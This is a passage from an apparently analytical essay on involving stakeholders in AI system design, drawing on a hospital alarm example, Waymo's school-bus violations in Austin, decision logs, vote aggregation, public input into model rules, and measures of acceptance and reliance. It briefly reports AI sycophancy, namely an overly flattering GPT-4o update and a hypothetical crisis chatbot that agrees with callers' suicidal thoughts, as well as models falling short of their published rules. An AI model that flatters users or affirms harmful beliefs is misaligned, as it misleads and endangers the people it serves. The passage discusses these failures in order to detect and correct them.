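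Members of the public can test some systems too, including people the developer would not have thought to invite. In 2020, Twitter users noticed that the site's automatic photo cropping seemed to select white faces over Black ones, and posted pairs of pictures to demonstrate it. Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra (2021), who worked at the company, confirmed a bias in controlled tests, but found it was smaller than the most striking posts suggested. Twitter stopped automatically cropping most pictures.

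Public testing suits systems that people can try without hurting anyone. A hospital can let former patients attack a copy of its patient alarm running on invented records, but nobody should experiment with an alarm that is monitoring a patient.

### Reporting hazards after release

Some hazards appear only after a system has been in use for months, for example when a ward starts treating a new kind of patient or the vendor updates the software. Schlicht (2025), in *Human-centered design of artificial-intelligence-assisted work systems in healthcare*, describes two workshops at which 25 people from German research, government, insurance, unions and industry discussed AI in healthcare. They recommended that developers let healthcare staff report harmful events and suggest improvements, and use what staff report to revise the design. They wanted this even for systems that the law does not class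 as high-risk. Few of the participants provided care themselves, and nobody has yet tested the tools that came out of the workshops.

A reporting channel needs somebody who has to answer, a deadline, and a person who can switch the system off. Many organisations provide only an email address. Patients' relatives also need a way in, because they may notice a problem that the staff have missed. The hospital could use a scheme like this one:

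| Report | Who answers | Deadline | Who can act |
|---|---|---|---|
| A patient is in danger now | Nurse in charge | At once | The nurse can return the ward to its old alarm |
| The alarm may have missed someone | Head of patient safety | 24 hours | The head of patient safety can stop the alarm throughout the hospital |
| The same fault appears twice | Vendor | Two weeks for a diagnosis | The hospital can withhold payment |
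| A patient or relative complains | Complaints officer outside the project | One week | The officer can require a safety review |

The nurse can realistically stop the new alarm only if the old one still works, so the hospital should keep the old one after the new one arrives. It should also publish how many reports it received and what it did about them, without identifying patients, because people who hear nothing back are likely to stop reporting. In Eindhoven, nurses told Gardenier and colleagues they were irritated that the developers of another monitoring device they used never told them whether it helped patients.

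Developers need a channel for reporting hazards even when users like a system. Early testers liked OpenAI's 2025 update to GPT-4o, for example, but it proved excessively flattering. Someone who enjoys a system's behaviour is also unlikely to report it as a hazard.

### Robotaxis and school buses in Austin

Reports matter most when the people at risk are not customers. In Austin, Texas, drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and extended stop arms. In the autumn of 2025, the city's school district found that Waymo's driverless taxis were driving past its buses while children got on and off. Passenger ratings would have been a poor way to discover this, because the danger was to children in the street and some of the taxis were empty.

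The district had excellent evidence because every bus carries several cameras to catch drivers who pass illegally (FOX 7 Austin, *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*). It reviewed its footage after a Waymo passed a bus in Atlanta (FOX 7 Austin, *Waymo to file voluntary software recall regarding self-driving cars*). A media report of the Atlanta incident also led NHTSA (2025), the US vehicle safety regulator, to open an investigation that October.

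On 20 November the district's lawyers wrote to Waymo that the district had counted 19 violations since the start of the school year, about 1.5 a week (Austin ISD, 2025). In one, a car drove past a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. Five came after 5 November, when Waymo had assured the district that it had updated its software to solve the problem. The district demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the roads from 5:20 to 9:30 in the morning and from 3 to 7 in the afternoon, and asked for confirmation the same day.

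Waymo refused, and the district's police chief, Wayne Sneed, said the company "did not agree with our risk assessment" (WSMV, *Self-driving Waymo vehicles repeatedly passed stopped school buses, officials say*, 2025). Waymo believed its recent updates had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses (Axios, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025). The city could not overrule the company because Austin's officials are forbidden from regulating autonomous vehicles (The Texas Tribune, 2026).

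The federal regulator had more power but moved slowly. On 24 November Topka (2025), an NHTSA official, emailed Waymo to ask whether it had stopped operating at those times or planned to. A formal request for information followed on 3 December. According to CBT News, Waymo had until 20 January to answer. That was two months after the district had asked for a reply within a day.

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the fault to an update that changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. A car would slow or stop for a school bus, then drive on because its software determined that it was blocking the bus. Nobody could have discovered this cause from a bus's video. Waymo recorded the first known case through its own monitoring on 22 September, but its engineers identified the behaviour only in October, while investigating a rise in such incidents.

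An internal committee approved a fix on 30 October, and Waymo installed it between 5 and 17 November. Some of the cars in the district's five later cases may therefore still have had the old software. On 2 December Waymo's safety board decided on a formal recall of 3,067 vehicles. The company reported that no collisions had resulted from the fault.

The violations continued after the fix. By 1 December Waymo had received 20 citations that school year, a district spokesman told CBS News. Waymo had linked only 12 citations to the fault in its recall, so the district may well have been recording more than one problem.

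On 12 January 2026, an unoccupied car stopped for a bus and sent a question to a remote human assistant in Michigan: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, notes that five other vehicles also passed the bus. Correcting the software's predictions would not have prevented this incident, because a person made the mistake.

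Those five vehicles lend some support to Waymo's comparison with human drivers. School Transportation News reports that the district sees a little over 7,000 illegal passes, so Waymo's share is tiny. But there are far fewer Waymos than other cars, and the comparison doesn't address the district's request to keep the cars off the road for about eight hours on school days until Waymo had solved a known problem. Waymo alone decided whether that was worth the inconvenience to passengers, which was partly a question of values.

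In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 vehicles to find out whether the fix was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA identified happened after Waymo said the fix was complete. The inquiry could lead to another recall, but opening it does not mean NHTSA has found that the fix failed. Waymo says it has received no school bus citations since March (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, 2026). That is encouraging, though the period includes the summer holidays.

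The public can't easily check how much has improved. Bot Mutiny's blog post *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports that the regulator treats the total number of incidents as confidential. A year after the district's letter, the families whose children ride the buses still don't know how many incidents there have been.

### What users cannot reveal

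The Austin cameras worked because the fault was visible and happened every week. Rare failures are much harder for users to find, and a short trial may miss them too. Suppose the vendor changes the alarm for patients on the heart drug, and the hospital repeats its silent trial. Twelve patients on the drug get worse in three months, and the alarm catches all twelve. If its true miss rate were *p*, the chance of no misses in *n* independent emergencies would be (1 − *p*)^*n*. With twelve emergencies, that chance is 5% when *p* is about 22%. The perfect result therefore would not rule out, with 95% confidence, that the alarm misses one in five of these emergencies.

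When *n* is large, the limit is roughly 3/*n*. To show that the alarm misses fewer than 1% of such patients, the hospital would need about 300 emergencies with no misses, which would take more than six years at this rate. Engineers can test the alarm faster by running it on old records from many hospitals or on simulated patients. The nurse can tell them which patients to look for, since a large set of records is little use unless someone separates out the people taking that drug.

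Individuals also have difficulty seeing biases between groups. A patient knows that the alarm missed her, but not whether it misses women more often than men. In Amsterdam, only a comparison of error rates revealed Smart Check's bias against women and Dutch applicants. Teams should run such comparisons after every significant change, both for groups the law protects and for groups that participants have named.

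Specialists should look for other hazards from the start. A nurse can't tell by using the alarm whether an intruder could switch it off through the hospital's network, so the hospital should hire security testers to try. Engineers should also test the system by cutting the power, corrupting the data and overloading it, because ward staff may not see these conditions until they put a patient at risk.

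Harms that develop slowly are especially hard to catch. Nurses in Eindhoven worried that new colleagues would not learn to judge a patient's condition if a camera did most of the monitoring. The problem could take years to show, and the nurses affected might not notice it because they would have nothing to compare their skill with. A hospital could check by asking its nurses once a year to assess some patients without seeing the camera's measurements, then comparing their judgements with what happened to those patients. It would need to start before the camera is installed, to have a record of the nurses' earlier skill.

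## Turning what people say into design decisions

A hospital that looks hard for hazards will collect hundreds of comments, but few that an engineer can act on directly. For example, "Patients on that drug never get a fast pulse" is a fact about a heart drug. Before engineers can use it to change the alarm, somebody has to turn it into a requirement (a statement of what the alarm must do) and a test that the alarm could fail. Somebody with authority then has to decide what happens if the alarm fails the test.

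A requirement should describe a result and leave the method to the vendor. The nurse who noticed the gap knows her patients, but she may not know which sensor would close it. So the hospital could require the new alarm to catch every emergency that the present alarms catch among patients on the drug, rather than write "add a blood pressure sensor". It could test this by running both alarms on old records. As with the purpose statement, it should set the pass mark before anyone sees the results.

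### The decision log

A decision log records what became of each comment. Three entries for the hospital alarm might look like this:

| | Night nurse | Second nurse | Former patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comment | "Patients on that drug never get a fast pulse." | "I don't want a machine deciding when I look at a patient." | "My daughter should see my readings at home." |
| Requirement | Catch every emergency among these patients that the present alarms catch | A good score must never replace a regular visit | Show readings to relatives whom the patient has chosen |
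| Test | Run both alarms on records of 300 past emergencies | Count visits before and during a one-month trial | None |
| Decision | Not installed on the heart ward; the vendor has until June to fix it | Rule adopted; a panel will decide whether the ward gets the alarm at all | Refused |
| Reason | The new alarm missed four patients whom the present alarms caught | The rule protects visits but does not settle her objection | Nobody is free at night to answer relatives' questions about the readings |
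| Who decided | Head of patient safety | Head nurse | Project manager |
| How the hospital told them | Phone call, 14 May | Conversation, 16 May | Letter, 20 May, naming someone who can review the refusal |

The log keeps each person's own words beside the requirement because turning a comment into a requirement often changes its meaning. The second nurse objected to a machine having authority over her attention. The hospital turned this into a rule about visits, which it can test but which isn't quite what she said. Anyone who reads both can see the difference, and the hospital can ask her whether the rule helps.

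Refusals deserve the most care, because any project will look responsive if the hospital logs only the suggestions it adopted. The hospital's board might learn from a full log that every refused suggestion would have cost the vendor money.

The hospital should also record people's replies. When the night nurse hears that the heart ward is keeping its old alarms, she may point out that agency nurses move between wards and won't know which alarm they are listening to. This new hazard needs its own entry. Any version the hospital publishes should use codes instead of names, or nurses will stop reporting their colleagues' shortcuts.

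### When stakeholders disagree

Some disagreements are about facts. If doctors think the alarm wakes patients and nurses think it doesn't, the hospital can count how many patients it wakes. Disagreements that remain after everyone accepts the count are harder to resolve.

Suppose the alarm sounds too often at night. Rule X would raise the alarm's threshold between midnight and six, so only the most worrying readings set it off. Rule Y would keep the threshold but send warnings to the nurses' handsets instead of a speaker by the bed. The hospital asks 80 staff and 20 patients which rules they approve of, and they may approve of both.

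| | Staff who approve | Patients who approve | Pooled votes | Approval rates multiplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule X | 60 of 80 (75%) | 2 of 20 (10%) | 62 | 0.75 × 0.10 = 0.075 |
| Rule Y | 48 of 80 (60%) | 13 of 20 (65%) | 61 | 0.60 × 0.65 = 0.39 |

X wins by one vote if the hospital pools the votes, while Y wins easily if it multiplies the groups' approval rates.

A hospital that pools the votes assumes that everyone should count equally, however much they stand to lose, and that it invited the right mix of people. Whoever sent the invitations also set how much weight staff and patients each had, probably without knowing it. Here the mix decided the result. With 60 staff and 40 patients and the same approval rates, Y would have won by 62 to 49.

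A hospital that multiplies the groups' approval rates assumes that each group should count equally, whatever its size. The product is the chance that a randomly chosen member of staff and a randomly chosen patient would both approve. If one group unanimously rejects a rule, the score is zero. This stops the staff from outvoting the patients, but it would also let three managers, counted as a separate group, block a rule that everyone else wanted.

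The result also depends on who draws the groups. Suppose the hospital sorts the same 100 people by ward, with 40 staff and 10 patients on each of two wards. X might get 31 votes on both wards, and Y 30 on one and 31 on the other. X now wins by 0.384 to 0.372, because patients are a minority in each group and the staff votes outweigh their objection. Dividing the staff by profession also helps X, since each extra staff group adds another factor in its favour. If all the professions voted alike, nine staff groups would be enough for X to win. The hospital should therefore define the groups before the vote, according to how the rules could hurt people, and publish each group's approval rate with the final score.

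People can also talk before they vote, which may improve the options. The 32 staff who rejected Y might explain that the handsets go flat by four in the morning, and spare batteries could change many of their minds. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* describes a similar shift at a forum on AI agents, which are systems that act on a user's behalf. Participants were wary of letting agents handle medical or financial tasks, but became more open to it if the agent had to ask for approval before finalising anything.

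Discussion does not always produce agreement. *The urban right to AI* (Mushkani, 2026) describes a project in which Montréal residents rated pictures of streets. Structured discussion reduced their disagreement on some criteria but not on others, and they agreed less about whether a street was inclusive than about some of its more visible qualities. Mushkani wants cities to document such disagreements instead of treating them as noise. The project also tuned an image generator with the help of 30 community organisations and asked residents to compare its pictures with the original model's. They preferred the tuned model in 700 judgements and the original in 300, and were neutral in 1,100. A developer could truthfully report that the tuned model was chosen in 70% of the judgements that expressed a preference, and leave out that most judgements expressed none.

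Deliberation also takes time that many people don't have. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) proposes that AI agents deliberate on people's behalf. As with models trained to vote for people, an agent may keep arguing for views the person would have dropped during the discussion.

The hospital should first exclude any rule that makes a group of patients less safe than they are now. If rule X would make the alarm miss patients on the heart drug, for example, even unanimous approval could not justify it, because most of the voters don't take the drug. Multiplying approval rates wouldn't solve this problem if only two of the 20 patients take it. Once the hospital has excluded such rules, it can let people discuss the rest and hold a vote if they still disagree.

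AI companies set limits of this kind too. OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) separates defaults, which users can change, from hard rules, which neither users nor outside developers can override. The hard rules mostly forbid behaviour that could contribute to catastrophes, physical harm or crime. Such limits can protect a minority from a majority, but somebody has to choose them, and the log should include their reasons too.

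### When nobody can list the users

Unlike a hospital, which knows who its patients are, a company that releases a general-purpose model doesn't know who will use it or why. The next user might want a recipe, legal advice or help with suicidal thoughts, so the company can't list the groups affected and invite people from each. Companies have tried asking samples of the public about general rules and experts about particular dangers. They also train models on users' ratings, which raises separate problems.

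*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known experiment in training a model on principles from the public, which Anthropic and the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project ran in 2023. A survey company recruited 1,002 US adults, chosen to match the population by age, gender, income and region. The researchers screened out people who were unfamiliar with generative AI. Participants proposed rules for a chatbot and voted on one another's proposals.

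Participants submitted 1,127 statements, which the researchers reduced to 275 by removing duplicates, nonsense, offensive remarks and anything irrelevant to the training method. For example, they removed "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model could not do this. Software then sorted participants into two groups by how they had voted, and the researchers multiplied the groups' approval rates, as in the hospital example. They kept statements that scored at least 0.723, which corresponds to about 85% approval in each group. The researchers set this threshold themselves, without a vote, so that the public's list would contain 95 distinct ideas, the same number as Anthropic's list.

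*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that this process is still a kind of majority rule. Multiplication partly answers this, but only for groups that the software detects. A few people with experience of psychosis, scattered across both groups, could all have rejected a rule without changing its score much.

The researchers then trained two models that differed only in their rules, one using the public's list and the other Anthropic's. The public's model showed less bias in all nine social categories tested and did equally well on language and mathematics. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained why scientists think it was real, while the other model refused to answer. Human raters noticed little difference in helpfulness or harmlessness. The paper reports one barely significant gap, but labels it so inconsistently that it is hard to tell which model did better.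 Huang and colleagues also had no direct way to measure whether either model followed its rules.

Anthropic still made the final decisions. Peter and Devlin (2025) report in *Decentralising LLM Alignment* that Anthropic used only one principle from the public vote in its later models. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles* that the company rewrote the rules altogether in January 2026 and moved away from a simple list. Lawfare treats it as an open question whether outsiders will have any real authority to amend the new document.

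### OpenAI's survey and its clinicians

For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to judge specific answers rather than propose principles. Each person reviewed 5 to 20 prompts and ranked four possible replies to each. About a third lived in the United States, and all had to read English. An AI model then ranked the same replies according to OpenAI's Model Spec, and its rankings agreed with the participants' about 80% of the time.

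This agreement is weaker support for the Model Spec than it seems. OpenAI selected the prompts and acknowledges that the ranking model's earlier training on human preferences probably affected how the model interpreted the rules. Some of the agreement may therefore come from the ranking model rather than the Model Spec.

OpenAI also compared two ways of turning the rankings into proposed rules. In one, an AI model looked for patterns of disagreement, and in the other, a researcher read people's explanations. For one conversation, the researcher inferred that participants would want the model to detect indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the automated method missed.

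OpenAI's internal reviewers decided what to change. According to *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), a summary by the AI news site LLMBase, they clarified that models may write political material for a broad audience. They refused to allow more tailored political material, which many participants wanted, because of the risk of targeting individuals on a large scale. They also postponed a decision on allowing erotica for consenting adults, which participants had supported. OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing the survey data and the changes it refused, but it did not check its final proposals with the participants.

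The erotica question shows that a survey majority may do little to settle a design decision. OpenAI conceded that participants had judged such content without weighing children's safety or emotional dependence, but in October 2025 it announced an "adult mode" anyway. In January 2026 its wellbeing advisers unanimously opposed the plan, warning of unhealthy dependence and saying that minors would get around the protections, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. OpenAI shelved the feature indefinitely in March. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) adds that OpenAI's age-estimation system was wrong about one user in ten. It also suggests that investors' objections may have been decisive, in which case the advisers did not necessarily have much influence.

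Surveys of the general public are an especially poor way to find out what people in crisis need. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. A random sample of 1,000 users would include one or two of them.

For these conversations, OpenAI consulted more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners from its network of nearly 300 clinicians. It does not explain how it chose them. They wrote model answers, rated replies for safety and advised on the general approach. OpenAI then updated ChatGPT's default model. It also revised the Model Spec to make clear that models should pay closer attention to indirect signs of suicide risk and avoid affirming delusions.

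In difficult test conversations, clinicians found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable replies from OpenAI's newer model than from GPT-4o. OpenAI's more prominent figure, a reduction of 65% to 80%, measures the drop in replies that fell short of its own definitions of good behaviour, so the clinicians' ratings are better evidence. But the clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time about whether a reply was desirable. OpenAI does not say how it resolved these disagreements or who made the final decisions, though presumably the company did.

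The clinicians were also standing in for people in crisis, some of whom may be able to explain why they didn't call a helpline that a chatbot recommended. OpenAI mentions user research but does not report consulting people who had been through such a crisis.

### Newer efforts

The forum on AI agents brought together six companies: Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft. In November 2025, 503 people in nationally representative samples from the United States and India received balanced briefings, questioned experts and talked in small groups. They wanted agents to ask users about cultural norms instead of guessing them, and to make it clear when people were dealing with an AI. Neither the Stanford lab's account nor Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) names a product that changed as a result or commits a company to act on the findings. The lab planned a second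 forum for 2026 with more companies.

Anthropic has held conversations with scholars, clergy and philosophers from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. Its *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* does not explain how it chose them, but it does describe an experiment that came out of one session. Participants discussing how character forms kept returning to the way a mentor can act as an external conscience. Researchers then gave Claude, Anthropic's model, a tool for requesting a reminder of its ethical commitments during a task. Claude misbehaved markedly less in several internal tests, though Anthropic does not yet know how much of this came from the reminder and how much from the pause. Anthropic still decides whether to act on what participants say, since it says only that the conversations "might inform" Claude's rules and training.

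OpenAI's staff likewise control the Model Spec. Anyone at the company can propose a change, and a group from several departments approves the final version. OpenAI says public feedback has led to many changes, but members of the public have no vote.

Even when the public changes a rule, the model may not follow it. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google against their developers' published guidelines and found consistent gaps. GPT-4.1 scored 79% on average and did worse on avoiding political manipulation. In March 2026, OpenAI acknowledged that its current models still did not fully follow the Model Spec, and released tests to track the gap. A company's decision log therefore needs a test of the model's behaviour for each new rule, just as the hospital's log needs one for the alarm.

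### Specific uses or the underlying model

Suresh and colleagues argued in 2024 that participation has to be grounded in specific domains, because asking people for ideas about a general system leads to limited results and frustration. Peter and Devlin agree, and contrast a chatbot that advises voters with a character in a video game. A rule that the AI must always be impartial would suit the chatbot but ruin the character. People asked about AI in general can offer little more than rules like this, while a nurse asked about her own ward can describe the night shift. A specific use also gives the team something to test, because a model without a defined use has no normal operating conditions in which to measure harm.

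But a crisis charity that adapts a general-purpose model inherits its faults. If the model flatters its users, the charity's volunteers may not be able to stop it by rewriting the greeting and adding local phone numbers. Many people use general chatbots directly, and no charity or hospital will hold a workshop about a use it didn't set up. For these people, the developer's defaults matter most. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, the model with the public's rules was less biased, which suggests that the public can improve those defaults. But we can't tell from one experiment with an early model how well this works in general.

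OpenAI's work with clinicians suggests a compromise. The developer picks one dangerous situation, such as a conversation about suicide, and asks people who understand it to judge the model's replies. The question is specific enough to answer well, and the resulting change reaches everyone who uses the model. This works only for situations the developer has thought of, so organisations that build on the model need a way to report others.

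A charity in this position should add a column to its log showing who can fix each problem. If its volunteers find that the chatbot agrees with callers who say their families would be better off without them, the charity can try to correct this with its own instructions and tests, and should report the fault to the developer. If the chatbot still fails the tests and the developer does not fix the model, the charity should keep the chatbot away from callers in crisis.

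## Measuring more than acceptance

A chatbot can fail a charity's safety tests and still get excellent ratings from its users. Nurses may like an alarm and follow it even when it is wrong. An organisation that collects user ratings therefore needs to know what they measure and what else it should measure.

### What acceptance questionnaires ask

*Acceptability of AI Assistants for Privacy* (Xu, Tamò-Larrieux and Rossi, 2025) reports that most studies of whether people accept AI rely on two models or their extensions. The older is the Technology Acceptance Model (TAM), which Fred Davis developed in the 1980s to explain why office workers did or didn't use new software. In TAM, people's intention to use a system predicts whether they use it. They intend to use it if they believe it will help them do their job (perceived usefulness) and take little effort to use (perceived ease of use). Ease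 also affects intention indirectly, because people tend to find an easy system more useful.

In 2003 Viswanath Venkatesh and colleagues merged TAM with seven other models into the Unified Theory of Acceptance and Use of Technology (UTAUT). It keeps usefulness and ease under new names and adds two factors: whether people who matter to the user think she should use the system, and whether she has the equipment and help she needs. A UTAUT-style questionnaire for the hospital alarm might ask nurses how far they agree with these statements, on a scale from 1 to 7:

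| Factor | Statement |
|---|---|
| Usefulness | The alarm would help me notice sooner that a patient is getting worse. |
| Ease of use | I would find the alarm easy to use on a night shift. |
| Social influence | The senior nurses think I should use the alarm. |
| Support | Someone would help me if the alarm stopped working. |
| Intention | I intend to use the alarm when it arrives. |

These models are good at predicting what people intend to do. In the original tests, UTAUT accounted for about 70% of the variation in employees' intentions, though such models usually predict actual use less well. The results can help a hospital plan a launch. For example, if nurses rate the alarm as useful but expect no help when it breaks, the hospital can put a technician on the night shift.

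None of the five statements would reveal that the alarm misses patients on a heart drug. The first comes closest, but it measures what a nurse believes, and a nurse who has never seen the alarm miss anyone could honestly give it a 7. A chatbot that flattered its users could score well on all five. The patients don't fill in the questionnaire, so the hospital would learn very little about acceptability from even a perfect score.

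A questionnaire can also miss the things people care about most. Xu and colleagues held focus groups about software that would make privacy decisions on a person's behalf. Participants talked about usefulness, but they also wanted a kill switch, and they cared whether a public body or a company ran the service and whether one provider could gain a monopoly. The 26 potential users were recruited through a Dutch law faculty, so they were probably keener on regulation than most people, but ease-of-use ratings would miss a worry about monopoly in any group.

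The word "accept" covers several attitudes. *Public Perceptions and Acceptance of Socially Intelligent AI Agents* (Mathur, Liang and colleagues, April 2026) reports a survey of 200 US adults about chatbots and robots in homes and hospitals, such as one that would alert a care team to a patient's distress. Participants rated whether they would seek out each agent, whether they would avoid it, and whether they would be glad it existed for others. They supported the agents far more for other people than for themselves, so a developer could report very different levels of "acceptance" depending on which rating it used.

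Mathur and colleagues told participants to assume that the agents performed at least as well as an average human. This was sensible, because the researchers wanted reactions to the idea rather than guesses about its quality, and surveys about products that don't exist yet often need some such assumption. But a company that later cites the results as support for its actual product is assuming that the product performs that well, which it ought to test.

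### How a little influence raises acceptance

Participation can raise these scores without improving the system. *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice* (Lind, Kanfer and Earley, 1990) describes an experiment in which students worked towards a goal that an experimenter had set. Some could give their opinion before the experimenter chose the goal, others could give it only afterwards, when it could no longer change anything, and a third group could not give an opinion at all.

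Students who spoke before the decision rated the procedure fairest, but those who spoke afterwards still rated it fairer than those who didn't speak did. A hospital that consults its nurses after signing the contract can therefore expect better fairness ratings than one that doesn't consult them. People may value being heard for its own sake, which is a good reason to listen to them, but it makes a fairness rating weak evidence that they influenced the decision.

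A small amount of real control has a similar effect. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey asked people to predict how well high school students had done on a mathematics test, and paid them more for accurate predictions. Participants could use their own predictions or those of a statistical model that was off by 17.5 percentile points on average.

In the first study, with 288 participants, 32% of those who had to accept the model's predictions unchanged chose to use it. The share was 76% among those who could adjust each prediction by up to 10 points, and 73% among those who could overrule half of the predictions. The second study, with 816 participants, tested how much control people needed.

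| What people could change | Share who chose the model |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 47% |
| Up to 2 points | 68% |
| Up to 5 points | 71% |
| Up to 10 points | 71% |

People who could adjust the model's predictions by up to two points out of 100 changed them by only 1.3 on average. Yet this small amount of control raised the model's use about as much as a limit five times as large. In a third study, Dietvorst and colleagues found that people who could modify the predictions were also more satisfied with the process and more likely to think the model performed better than they did.

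In these studies, the model predicted better than most participants did, so those who could adjust it made smaller errors and earned more. But the method does not require an accurate model. If the hospital let nurses move the alarm's threshold by 2%, they might well become more willing to use the alarm, including on the ward where it misses patients.

Decades of research on ordinary software fit this pattern. He and King (2008), in *The Role of User Participation in Information Systems Development*, combined 82 studies and found that user participation had minimal to moderate benefits, with stronger effects on users' attitudes and behaviour than on productivity. They recommend that developers make potential users feel psychologically involved if the goal is acceptance, and use participation to learn about users' work if the goal is productivity. A project could therefore gain full acceptance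 without ever trying to make the system productive.

A later review, *Does Involving Users in Software Development Really Influence System Success?* (Abelein, Sharp and Paech, 2013), drew on 86 studies and found 133 statistically significant links between user involvement and success, of which 92% were positive. But it counted only significant links, so studies that found no effect could not lower the percentage. "Success" usually meant satisfaction, which 50 of the studies measured, while only 17 measured the quality of the system. Results for finishing on time and within budget varied widely, with correlations from −0.47 to 0.51. None of the six kinds of success in the review covers harm to people who don't use the system.

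There is some evidence that influence improves people's work as well as their mood. *Effects of the User Participation Process and Task Meaningfulness* describes an experiment on designing a payroll input screen, in which people with more say in the decisions performed better on an objective measure and judged the process fairer. But the hospital can't assume that people who feel better about the process will also work better.

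### What users believe about the benefits

People who use a system every day may at least be able to tell whether it helps them. Software developers should be good at this because they know their own work and see the results quickly. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested them in early 2025. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers, who listed 246 real tasks on projects they knew well. The researchers randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI.

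Beforehand, the developers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut the time by 20%. Their tasks actually took 19% longer with AI. Outside experts in economics and machine learning also predicted large savings, so users' enthusiasm alone doesn't explain the error.

The 19% slowdown is out of date, because AI coding tools have improved a lot since then, and it applied only to experienced developers working on large, familiar projects. The developers' mistaken belief is more relevant here, because a satisfaction survey would have shown the tools saving them a fifth of their time.

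Starting in August 2025, METR tried to update the result with 57 developers and better tools. METR (2026) estimates that tasks took 18% less time with AI for developers who had been in the first trial and 4% less for new recruits, but both estimates are compatible with no effect. METR thinks the true savings are probably larger, but it could not measure them because some developers refused to join when they would have to do half their tasks without AI, and 30% to 50% of those who joined said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. Lower pay than in the first trial probably made this worse.

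Once people like a system enough, they may no longer agree to the comparison that would show whether it works. The hospital should therefore either measure its nurses' emergency response times before it installs the new alarm, or introduce the alarm on a few randomly chosen wards first.

Surveys cost less than trials and can cover things that a trial can't measure, but their results depend heavily on wording. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. When asked how much more valuable their work had become, respondents gave median answers between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the question. These answers can differ because some of the tasks people finish faster, such as building a dashboard nobody needs, add little value.

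METR's staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported smaller gains in value than any other group. METR also examined seven people who reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It could see the work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

### Following good advice and rejecting bad advice

Many AI systems give advice, and their benefit depends on what people do with it. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies of how to measure this. Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Over-reliance is following wrong advice, and under-reliance is rejecting right advice. Trust is an attitude, so a trust score measures none of these. A nurse on a night shift may have to rely on an alarm she distrusts, or she may trust an alarm because it usually agrees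 with her.

An overall acceptance rate measures behaviour, but it counts following a wrong recommendation the same as following a right one. Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 900 are right and 100 are wrong, and a hospital tries two screen designs. Rejecting a right recommendation or following a wrong one counts as an error.

| | Design A | Design B |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations followed | 855 of 900 (95%) | 828 of 900 (92%) |
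| Wrong recommendations followed | 80 of 100 (80%) | 30 of 100 (30%) |
| Acceptance rate | 93.5% | 85.8% |
| Right recommendations rejected | 45 | 72 |
| Total errors | 125 | 102 |

A hospital that compared only acceptance rates would choose A, which leads to 23 more errors.

But staff who followed every recommendation without checking would make 100 errors, slightly fewer than with either design. With B, staff catch 70 wrong recommendations but reject 72 right ones, so their judgement doesn't reduce the total number of errors. It is worth having only if one kind of error is more serious than the other. If following a wrong recommendation does twice as much harm as rejecting a right one, the weighted totals are 205 for A, 132 for B and 200 for following everything, and B is clearly the best.

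The weights can also favour A. Suppose all the recommendations are to call a doctor. Following a wrong one wastes ten minutes of the doctor's time, while rejecting a right one may leave a patient to die. If the second error is ten times as bad, A scores 530 and B scores 750. For recommendations to skip a check, following a wrong one is the worse error, because it puts the patient in danger. The hospital should count the two types of recommendation separately, and patients should have a say in the weights, since they bear most of the harm.

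To measure appropriate reliance, the hospital needs cases in which it already knows the right answer. Most of the studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used the same basic procedure. A nurse would read a past case and write down what she would do, then see the system's recommendation and decide again. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes two common ways to score the change. One is the share of people who switch to the system's answer. The other, called weight of advice, is how far they move towards it:

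weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (system's estimate − first estimate)

If a nurse first estimates a patient's risk at 20%, sees the system's estimate of 60% and revises hers to 50%, the weight she gives the system's estimate is 30 ÷ 40, or 0.75. That weight would be the same whether the patient collapsed an hour later or went home, so the hospital also has to compare her estimates with what happened.

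The test must include enough wrong advice. If the system is right 90% of the time, 50 ordinary cases would contain only about five mistakes. Adding more mistakes makes the test quicker, but nurses who notice how often the system errs may become more suspicious than they would be on the ward. The hospital should plant wrong advice only in past or invented cases.

### Do explanations help?

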